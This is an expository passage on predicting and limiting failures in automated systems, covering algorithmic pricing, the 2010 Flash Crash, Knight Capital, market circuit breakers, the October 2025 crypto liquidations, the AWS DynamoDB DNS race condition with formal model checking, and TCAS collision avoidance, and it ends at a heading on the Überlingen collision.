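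Each rule makes sense on its own. The first keeps profnath slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, so it had to charge more than profnath. Either seller could have predicted its own next price from the other's current one. But predicting where the prices were going required multiplying the two factors, and neither seller seems to have known the other's. If bordeebook had used 1.001, the product would have been just under 1 and both prices would have slowly fallen. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the rise, even if nobody had understood the cause.

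### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, thousands of automatic rules react to one another many times a second. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, suddenly dropped until it was nearly 1,000 points down for the day, then recovered to close down 348. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the crash. The account below follows the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

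The fall began in the E-mini, a contract traded in Chicago whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Bad news about European government debt had unsettled traders all day. By 2:30 pm the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. This loss of liquidity, as traders call it, meant that a large sale would move the price further than in the morning.

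At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time.

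| Time (pm) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The mutual fund's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders buy and resell over 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
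| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to rise |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling while prices are rising rapidly |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at realistic prices |

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. At 9 per cent of volume, the algorithm's rule required it to sell 2,430 contracts in response to this trading alone, about twelve times as many as the firms had added to their holdings. The rule depended on heavy trading being a sign of plentiful buyers. That afternoon, traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, and the orders waiting to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

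But the algorithm can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of its rule depended on who else was there to buy. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 in the next six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising.

A second crisis, in individual shares, started at about 2:45. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move so that people could check the data and how much risk the firm was carrying. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many paused at once, the buyers disappeared. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could keep up with only a few shares.

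Anyone selling at whatever price was available might now find only a stub quote, a placeholder price far from the real one that a dealer posts because exchange rules require it to quote something. Some shares sold for a cent or less and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 values, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes still changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, so a forecast of normal prices would have been right about nearly every share sold, but very wrong for anyone who sold at one cent.

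### The disagreement over causes

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, studied detailed records of E-mini trades and concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the heavy selling. In a 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these firms had contributed by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. In the version accepted for publication, the researchers instead emphasize a comparison of 6 May with the previous three days, which showed that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

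If that is right, someone who had studied these firms for three days could have forecast their trading on 6 May fairly well and still missed the crash. The firms traded much as usual, but in a market that had almost run out of other buyers.

Critics of the official account thought it put too much blame on the mutual fund. Nanex, a company that sells market data, examined the trades and argued that the fund's algorithm had mostly waited for buyers to accept its price, which would not push the market down the way the regulators described. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the E-mini by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He had been active on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. How much his orders added to the fall is still disputed.

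When the official report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton said in a statement, *Crash Cart* (2010), that "there was no one culprit". A more specific explanation may not be possible. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* points to a similar event on 15 October 2014, when the price of US government debt swung sharply. Investigators had data on individual participants but found no clear single cause. Even with a record of the trades, it is hard to say what would have happened if one participant had not traded, because the others would then have seen different prices and acted differently.

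### Knight Capital's eighth server

The cause of the 2012 loss is much clearer than that of the 2010 crash. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of about 45 minutes of mistaken trading. The details come from the SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

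Knight's order router, SMARS, took in customers' "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. For example, if a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, it stopped after ten purchases. Three changes over nine years turned this function into a trap:

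- In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005 programmers moved the counting step to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything had started it after that, it would have kept sending orders without end.
- In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. The new code reused the old switch, a yes/no value attached to an order, which had once activated Power Peg.

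A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, where "yes" still activated Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

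Senior staff saw a huge position growing at the opening, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to fix the router while it kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, and orders were still arriving with the switch set to "yes", so Power Peg started on them too.

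The team must have expected the previous software to restore the previous behaviour, and it would have if the incoming orders had also gone back to what they were in July. Knight's engineers could read all the code, and they could have run a copy of the eighth server and watched it fail within seconds. But they believed that all eight servers were the same, so they had no reason to test that one. They were wrong about the router's starting state, and understanding the rules better would not have corrected that.

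A much simpler check could have caught the fault. The SEC notes that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. Knight built up $6.65 billion in holdings in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

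Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards against that particular mistake but didn't consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Price jumps faster than a person can react

At Knight, people had 45 minutes to act. In other cases, a price has fallen and recovered before anyone could notice. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that the market behaves differently on such short timescales because only machines can take part. Its count of these events had already appeared in a preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012).

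They searched US share prices for crashes and spikes. To count as a crash, a price had to tick down at least ten times without ticking up and fall by more than 0.8 per cent, all in under 1.5 seconds. Spikes had to meet the same conditions in the other direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across all the shares. The months are from Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*.

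Johnson and colleagues found that events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in price data in which frequency varies with size raised to a fixed power. The power law stopped fitting when they included events shorter than about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for spikes. They compared these times with the 0.65 seconds a chess grandmaster takes to realise she is in checkmate.

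Their explanation is that programs crowd into the same strategies. In their model, each trading program bases its trades on whether the price went up or down at each of the last *m* steps, and there are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. With nine steps there are 1,024 strategies, so 100 programs will rarely use the same one. If very fast programs have to be simple and use only the last three steps, there are 16 strategies, and on average six programs use each of them. Programs with the same strategy then buy or sell together without coordinating, and the price jumps.

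The model fits the timing, but the price data don't show who traded, and Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations may be found. One possibility is a single large order. Suppose buyers are waiting to buy 100 shares at each five-cent step from $50.00 down to $49.50, and somebody sells 1,100 shares at whatever price is available. The exchange matches this order with eleven buyers in turn, and the price ticks down ten times and falls by 1 per cent within a few thousandths of a second. This counts as an ultrafast crash even though no algorithm has reacted to another.

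*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,529 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices from 2007 and 2008. In 57 per cent of crashes and 60 per cent of spikes, a single order moved the best quoted price by at least 0.5 per cent. In 40 per cent of crashes and 45 per cent of spikes, one order alone moved the price enough to meet the study's 0.8 per cent threshold for such an event. Goldman Sachs shares, whose list of waiting orders had many gaps, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple shares, whose list was densely filled, had nine.

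In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed market rules for the mini crashes. US rules protected only the best price on each exchange, and traders could use a special type of order that swept through many price levels on one exchange at once. Braun and colleagues report that Golub's group traced about 68 per cent of the events to such orders.

More recent data also suggest that missing buyers or sellers matter more than chains of reactions. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded shares in each of two years and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on one day in January, during a rush to buy certain shares. On average, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was already widening before an event started. Henrichs and colleagues think that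 traders of any kind can leave such gaps by cancelling orders, and that one ordinary order then makes the price jump.

None of this rules out interaction between algorithms. Braun and colleagues could time trades only to the nearest second, and roughly 40 per cent of their events had no dominant order. Computers did nearly all the trading by 2021, so the cancellations that left a gap may have been automatic reactions. The evidence supports Johnson and colleagues' claim that these events are too fast for people to interrupt, but it doesn't establish their explanation. Whatever the cause, a supervisor can limit such an event only with measures that are in place before it starts.

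### Halts, price bands, order limits and kill switches

The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 is the best-known evidence that halts work. The exchange's software stops trading when it calculates that the next trades would set off a cascade. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the next person's level. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. The regulators' slides from May 2010 show the rebound starting from this pause. But this is one case, and nobody can know whether the price would have turned anyway. The pause also covered only the E-mini, and individual shares hit their worst prices after it.

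Regulators introduced a new rule within weeks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that it required all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. Circuit breakers for the whole market already existed, but none had gone off on 6 May. Regulators later lowered the first market-wide threshold to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500.

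The market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On two of those days the index still closed more than 9 per cent down. A pause is useful when nothing has happened to justify selling, because it gives people time to find that out, but in March 2020 they had a good reason to sell.

A halt can even speed up a fall if traders expect it. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January the market reopened after the first halt and hit the 7 per cent limit within minutes, probably because people hurried to sell before they were locked in. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four days of trading.

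Under the price bands that the US introduced in 2013, exchanges normally may not carry out a trade in most large companies' shares at more than 5 per cent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. If the exchanges' software applies the rule correctly, no $50 share can suddenly sell for a cent, whatever the trading algorithms do. People can rely on this limit without forecasting individual trades, just as they can rely on a chess engine to make only legal moves without predicting which ones.

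The bands do not guarantee that a seller will find a buyer. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in fewer than 500 securities, many of them funds whose prices had fallen far below the value of the shares they held. The many pauses made it harder for dealers to work out what the funds were worth. The bands are also too wide to stop most ultrafast events, which can be price moves as small as 0.8 per cent. Braun and colleagues cite a finding that large one-minute price moves became only slightly less frequent between 2001 and 2013, though most of that period came before the bands were introduced.

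Each brokerage applies order limits before an order reaches the market. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset capital limits. Most of its requirements had applied for over a year when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. According to the SEC (2013), its case against Knight was the first under the rule, and Knight settled for $12 million.

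A mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 is a better test because the limits existed and partly worked. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. He had been able to dismiss a pop-up window of warnings without reading them all. British regulators found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the other $189 billion went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The automatic limit blocked more than half of the order without relying on anybody's attention, but a lower limit would have blocked all of it.

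A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one since 2018. There is little public evidence of how well kill switches work, partly because a firm that stops a fault in ten seconds has no reason to publicise it. Knight, which had no kill switch, lost about $10 million a minute if its losses built up evenly. At that rate, an employee with clear instructions to disconnect the router could have saved most of the money, even by acting slowly. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no such guidance.

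Disconnecting can also cause harm. A firm that stops halfway through a set of linked trades may be left with the risky half, and the second crisis in 2010 grew out of many firms' decisions to stop trading at the same time.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Automatic selling is easier to observe on cryptocurrency exchanges, because they publish many of the rules. A trader can deposit $10,000 and hold a contract on $100,000 of Bitcoin. A 10 per cent fall in Bitcoin's price would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's software closes, or "liquidates", the position slightly before that. Traders can calculate their liquidation price in advance. They can also look up other people's positions on Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain.

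Liquidations can cause further liquidations. Suppose that every 1 per cent fall in the price forces sales that push it down by another 0.5 per cent. An initial fall of 1 per cent then grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 per cent. If each 1 per cent forces a further 0.9 per cent, the total is 10 per cent. If it forces a further 1 per cent or more, the fall continues until new buyers arrive or the positions run out. As with the two booksellers, the outcome depends on whether a factor is above or below 1. The booksellers' factor was fixed, but this one depends on how many buyers are waiting, and they can withdraw their orders at any moment.

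On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth, and some smaller coins briefly lost over half their value. CoinGlass, a company that tracks these markets, counted about $19 billion in liquidations within a day, the largest total it had recorded. Crypto markets trade around the clock, and no single trading halt covers all the exchanges.

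People who knew the rules could have predicted that a sharp fall would force heavy selling, and roughly at which prices. They couldn't have used any exchange's code to predict the tariff threat or how many buyers would stay in the market afterward.

The exchanges also used a last resort. If an exchange can't close a losing position at a price that covers the debt, and its insurance fund can't make up the difference, its software closes the positions of traders on the winning side to help keep the exchange solvent. But some traders had bet on one coin rising and another falling, so that gains on one would offset losses on the other. When the software closed their winning bet, they were left with only the losing one. The exchanges had described this procedure in advance, but whether it would affect a particular trader depended on everyone else's positions as well as their own.

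On Binance, the largest exchange, the trouble came partly from the price its software used to value traders' deposits. Those deposits could include a token called USDe, meant to be worth one dollar. USDe briefly fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Because the software used Binance's own market price, it liquidated some traders whose deposits would have been large enough at the prices on other exchanges. Binance later compensated affected users and changed how it calculated the price.

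## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and databases to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, programs couldn't find DynamoDB, one of its databases, in the Northern Virginia region. The disruption lasted until the following afternoon and, according to InfoQ (2025), affected most AWS services in that region, the company's most popular. The failure surprised AWS even though the company had written all the programs involved and could read every line of them. Competing firms in a financial market, by contrast, can't see one another's rules.

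### How Amazon kept its address records

People and programs usually refer to computers by name, but computers need numerical addresses to reach each other. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name into an address, much as a phone's contact list turns a name into a number. A program that wants to use DynamoDB in Virginia first asks DNS for an address. If it doesn't get one, it can't connect, even if the database is working.

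DynamoDB has many addresses because requests in each region arrive at hundreds of load balancers, which distribute them among servers. DNS picks a load balancer at random in proportion to its weight, so one with a weight of 2 is picked twice as often as one with a weight of 1. Amazon has to change the weights when it adds servers and remove an address when part of the system fails. There are far too many DNS records to update by hand, so Amazon automated the work.

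AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers and their weights. Three Enactors apply the plans to Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue even if two Enactors fail.

Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explains the workers in more detail. A worker has to hold a lock before it changes an address, and only one worker can hold that lock at a time. The others wait and try again. The worker with the lock builds a complete new set of records beside the live ones, then switches a single pointer so that the service's name leads to the new set. Old sets pile up, so after a worker finishes applying a plan, it deletes any sets much older than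 its own.

### How a delayed worker emptied the address

Howard illustrated the failure with invented plan numbers. With two workers, A and B, it goes roughly like this:

1. A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use, which it is.
2. A fails to get the lock several times in a row and waits after each attempt. Meanwhile, the Planner writes dozens of newer plans.
3. B applies plan 145 and starts its clean-up of very old plans.
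4. A finally gets the lock and switches DynamoDB's regional address to plan 110, without repeating the check from step 1.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110, because it is 35 versions older than plan 145.

The service's name now led to records that no longer existed. DNS didn't report an error. It returned a valid reply containing no addresses.

The designers had considered that a worker might install a slightly old plan, which would be harmless because the next update would replace it. They hadn't imagined a worker falling so far behind that its plan would be old enough to delete. The lock stopped two workers from changing the same address at once, but it didn't ensure that the worker holding the lock had a recent plan.

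The next update should have repaired the damage quickly. But whenever a worker switched to a new plan, it also had to save a pointer to the previous one, in case an operator wanted to go back, and Route 53 made either both changes or neither. The previous plan no longer existed and the code couldn't handle a pointer to a missing plan, so every update failed. Having three workers didn't help, because all three had the same problem.

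The engineering blog Surfing Complexity (2025) lists five mechanisms that combined to cause the outage: the multiple workers, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the ability to go back to an earlier plan. Amazon had added all five to make the system more reliable.

### The repair and the spread to other services

The address disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers took 15 minutes to find it among the others. By 12:38 am they had identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source of the outage.

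Many of the engineers' repair tools depended on the broken workers. The records also had long random identifiers instead of readable names. Howard said this had seemed technically right when only machines read the records, but it slowed down tired people in the middle of the night. The engineers first repaired some of the tools, then restored the addresses by 2:25 am. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes longer because computers along the way had stored the empty reply.

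AWS took 2 hours and 37 minutes to restore the addresses, less than a fifth of the roughly 14½ hours it reports for the whole event. It spent most of the remaining time recovering EC2, which rents out virtual servers, and the systems that depend on it.

EC2's management software keeps a lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes by checking in. The check-in uses DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew huge numbers of leases at once. Suppose it could handle 100 a minute, 5,000 machines were waiting, and each attempt expired after ten minutes. Most attempts would expire in the queue and have to start again. AWS calls what happened congestive collapse and had no established procedure for recovering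 from it.

| Pacific time | Problem | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| From 2:25 am | Lease renewals expire before they finish | Limited new work and restarted the management software from 4:14 am |
| From 5:28 am | New virtual servers start, but a backlog delays their network settings | Reduced the load until delays returned to normal at 10:36 am |
| From 5:30 am | Health checks remove working load balancers from service | Turned off automatic removal at 9:36 am |

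The second problem caused the third. AWS's load-balancing service started using new servers before their network settings had arrived, so they failed its health checks even though nothing was wrong with them. When the settings arrived, the servers passed and returned to service, but then others failed. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which then removed more capacity. Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, lost some of its servers this way and couldn't replace them while EC2 was having trouble starting new ones.

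AWS had prepared its customer support site for a failure of this kind. The site moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass the system that held account details if that system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid data instead, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

### Four steps and six possible orders

The fault in the address records was a race condition, meaning the result depended on which worker finished a step first. A simplified version has four steps. The slow worker checks that its plan, which is older than the fast worker's, is newer than the live one, then applies it. The fast worker applies its plan, then deletes old ones. Each worker takes its steps in order, but the two workers' steps can be interleaved in any way. Neither worker can apply a deleted plan, and the slow worker stops if its check fails.

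| Order of events | Live plan at the end |
|---|---|
| Slow checks, slow applies, fast applies, fast deletes | New |
| Slow checks, fast applies, slow applies, fast deletes | **None** |
| Slow checks, fast applies, fast deletes, slow tries to apply | New |
| Fast applies, slow checks and gives up, fast deletes (three of the six orders) | New |

The last row covers three orders because the slow worker's unused second step could fall before or after the deletion, and its check could also come after the deletion. One order in six empties the address. Neither program is random, and anyone can work out the result of a given order. But the order depends on how long each message takes to travel and which worker gets the lock, and a person with a perfect copy of the programs still doesn't have that information.

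The number of possible orders rises quickly. If two processes take ten steps each, an order depends only on which ten of the twenty places belong to the first process, so there are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 orders. A third process with ten steps raises the number to about 5.55 trillion, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take 176 years.

The orders aren't equally likely, which makes the harmful ones harder to find. On a quiet test machine, the same few orders tend to recur. The outage needed one worker to lose the lock several times in a row while the others made rapid progress. Howard said a test of this code might run a million times without producing the sequence. If the test did fail once, a programmer might run it again, see it pass and blame the test equipment.

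A busy service runs its code far more often than its testers do. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reported that Amazon's S3 file storage was handling 1.1 million requests a second at busy times. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion error would occur about every 15 minutes. DNS plans change much less often, which probably helped this fault stay hidden.

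Engineers are more likely to find a bug that depends on the order of events if they control that order during testing. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes a simulator that runs all the parts of a system in a single thread and decides when each message arrives, so a tester can deliberately delay one worker. This works well for orders that somebody has thought of. The simulator can also try other orders at random, or try every order if the system is small enough.

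### Amazon's record with model checking

Since 2011 Amazon's engineers have also checked designs with TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how a system can change from one state to the next. They write a short model of the design and a property it must satisfy, such as "no worker ever deletes the live plan". A program called a model checker then tests the property in every state the model can reach from its initial state. If the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led there. Engineers don't have to predict the order in which steps will occur, because the checker covers every possible order, at least for a version of the system small enough for the check to finish.

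By 2014 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Newcombe and colleagues gave details of some of them:

| System | Part checked | Design faults found |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | Network algorithm | 2, and more in proposed improvements |
| S3 | Moving data in the background | 1, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Copying data between machines | 3 |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Managing disk volumes | 3 |
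| Lock manager | Shared data structure | None, but it missed one |
| Lock manager | Copying data and changing the set of machines | 1 |

One of the DynamoDB faults could have lost customers' data. The shortest sequence that produced it had 35 steps. Even with only two possibilities at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length. Engineers had missed the fault in design reviews, code reviews and long tests in which they deliberately lost and reordered messages. The engineer who designed that part of DynamoDB was convinced that more work of the same kind wouldn't have found it.

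In these reports, Amazon engineers describe their own work, and they wanted colleagues to adopt the method. But a model checker prints the exact steps that lead to a fault, so other engineers can confirm it. This evidence is harder to dismiss than a general claim that quality had improved.

The method protects only the parts of a system that somebody has modeled. In a discussion on the TLA+ mailing list after the outage, Markus quoted a 2022 paper in which DynamoDB's engineers said they had specified its core replication protocol in TLA+. Another participant pointed out that they hadn't necessarily checked everything, and that the race was in the DNS system. Howard confirmed in his talk that Amazon had no formal model of that system.

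His team built a model afterwards, with help from Amazon's AI assistant, and found that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race. A model from the design stage would therefore have passed its checks, and the outage could still have happened. The team then used the assistant to compare the new model with the code that was running that day. It found the differences that had caused the race, along with some harmless ones that were simplifications in the model.

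Newcombe and colleagues had acknowledged this gap. Engineers usually asked them how they knew that the code matched the checked design, and they replied that they didn't. Amazon has since built a tool, PObserve, that compares records of a running system with its model. This can reveal that the code has drifted from the design, but only through behaviour that has occurred, so it would miss a harmful order of events that has never come up.

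A simplification in the model can also hide a fault. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a small model from Amazon's public account, with one Planner and two workers. The checker stored 23,201 states and found a sequence in which a slow worker made plan 3 live and a faster one then deleted it. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a ChatGPT translation of this model into TLA+ that treated everything a worker did as one uninterrupted action, which removed the race. The race reappeared when the modeller split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Both modellers already knew which fault they were looking for. Someone who had chosen the single action before the outage would have found no race and had no obvious reason to doubt the result.

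What a formal check can find depends on the property being checked as well as the model. The fault in the lock manager could stop the system from ever making progress, and TLA+ missed it because the engineers had checked only that the system never did anything wrong. Slow collapses, such as the one in EC2, are even harder to catch. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 journal version of the paper, the engineers wrote that they knew of no feasible way to predict them. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon now studies them by simulation, but that the tools are still at an early stage. Even a perfect model of the DNS workers would probably not have revealed the lease problem.

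### Disabling, slowing and refusing

Nobody could have stepped in between the old plan going live and the clean-up deleting it. Amazon's engineers could still prevent a repeat, and did so by switching off the Planner and the workers in every region. When they finished at 5:38 am Pacific time, they knew the race could happen in any region, but not yet exactly what it was.

The existing records stay in place when the automation stops, so switching it off was safer than stopping can be for a trading firm halfway through a set of linked trades. Amazon temporarily could not add capacity automatically, but Howard said DynamoDB installs capacity well before it needs it. The team had a tested fix by 22 October and had restarted the automation everywhere by 28 October.

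A limit on the rate of change could have prevented the outage even if no one had known about the race. Howard said that most new plans came from routine adjustments that didn't need to happen quickly, and that the fault would never have appeared if the Planner had written fewer plans. If it had written only three while worker A was waiting, plan 110 would have been three versions old. The clean-up would not have deleted it, and the next update would have replaced it.

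Some changes have to be fast, such as moving traffic away from a failed data centre. Howard's team has considered a slow lane for routine changes and a fast lane for emergencies. But engineers would rarely use the fast lane, so they might discover it was broken only when they needed it. AWS has promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

The simplest safeguard is to refuse an empty result. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises engineers to keep the system in its previous state and raise an alert when data is empty or suspiciously short. No working database service should have zero addresses, so this rule requires no understanding of plans or locks.

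But the check would have to be in the clean-up, as a rule against deleting the live plan. A program that inspected new plans for missing addresses would have approved plan 110, which was full of addresses when worker A applied it. The check and the deletion also have to happen as one action that no other worker can interrupt, which is how Younas removed the fault from his model. If the clean-up looked up the live plan first and deleted the old ones a moment later, worker A could still switch plans in between, causing the same race.

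A separate run-time monitor could also have looked up the address in DNS every few seconds and restored the last working list if the reply was empty. Because the workers could no longer apply any plan, the monitor would have needed its own way to write to Route 53, which was working normally throughout.

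## Aircraft collision avoidance systems

Large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which advises pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop TCAS in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions, and later began work on a successor, ACAS X. Both systems follow fixed rules, and people have successfully forecast important parts of their behaviour. The forecasts have been least reliable where they depended on what pilots would do.

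### How TCAS II turns distance into seconds

TCAS II sends out radio signals about once a second, and equipment on nearby aircraft replies automatically with their altitude. An FAA booklet hosted by the aviation safety site SKYbrary explains that the system relies mainly on the time left until the two aircraft are closest, not on the distance between them. Engineers call this estimate tau:

tau in seconds = distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3,600

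Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when tau falls below 48 seconds, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. Below 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction for avoiding the other aircraft. For either advisory, the two aircraft must also be close in altitude, or about to be. Both advisories come later at lower altitudes.

Suppose two airliners are flying straight towards each other at 36,000 feet, each at 450 knots. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. The designers expect a pilot to respond within five seconds and then accelerate up or down at a quarter of the strength of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second).

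| Seconds left | Distance apart (nautical miles) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 35 | 8.75 | One crew gets the advisory to climb, the other to descend |
| 30 | 7.5 | Both pilots start to respond |
| 27 | 6.7 | Both aircraft reach 25 feet a second |
| 16 | 4.1 | They are 600 feet apart in height, and TCAS advises both to level off |

TCAS's target separation at this altitude is 600 feet. If only one pilot responds and the other aircraft stays level, the two aircraft reach that separation about four seconds before they pass. If that pilot takes ten seconds to respond instead of five, the aircraft pass slightly less than 590 feet apart.

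Tau alone would miss some dangerous situations. Two aircraft one nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots have a tau of 180 seconds, but a small turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at this altitude.

The software chooses between climbing and descending by projecting both manoeuvres forward and comparing the separation each would give. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation otherwise, then picks the mildest advisory that is sufficient. Anyone who had the positions and speeds of both aircraft could work through these rules on paper, but it would take them longer than 35 seconds.

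### How two aircraft avoid the same choice

Each aircraft runs its own copy of TCAS. If both copies advised a climb, the crews could follow the advice and still collide. To prevent this, an aircraft that selects a climb sends the other a message every second that restricts it to descending.

Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses first. If both detect it at the same moment, they may choose the same direction before either receives the other's message. This is a race condition, like the one in Amazon's address system, but the designers of TCAS anticipated it. Every aircraft's transponder has a unique number, and the aircraft with the higher number reverses its choice.

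This rule lets people predict that the two advisories will end up pointing in opposite directions, even if they don't know which aircraft will climb. The prediction depends on the messages getting through and the equipment working.

### The collision over Überlingen

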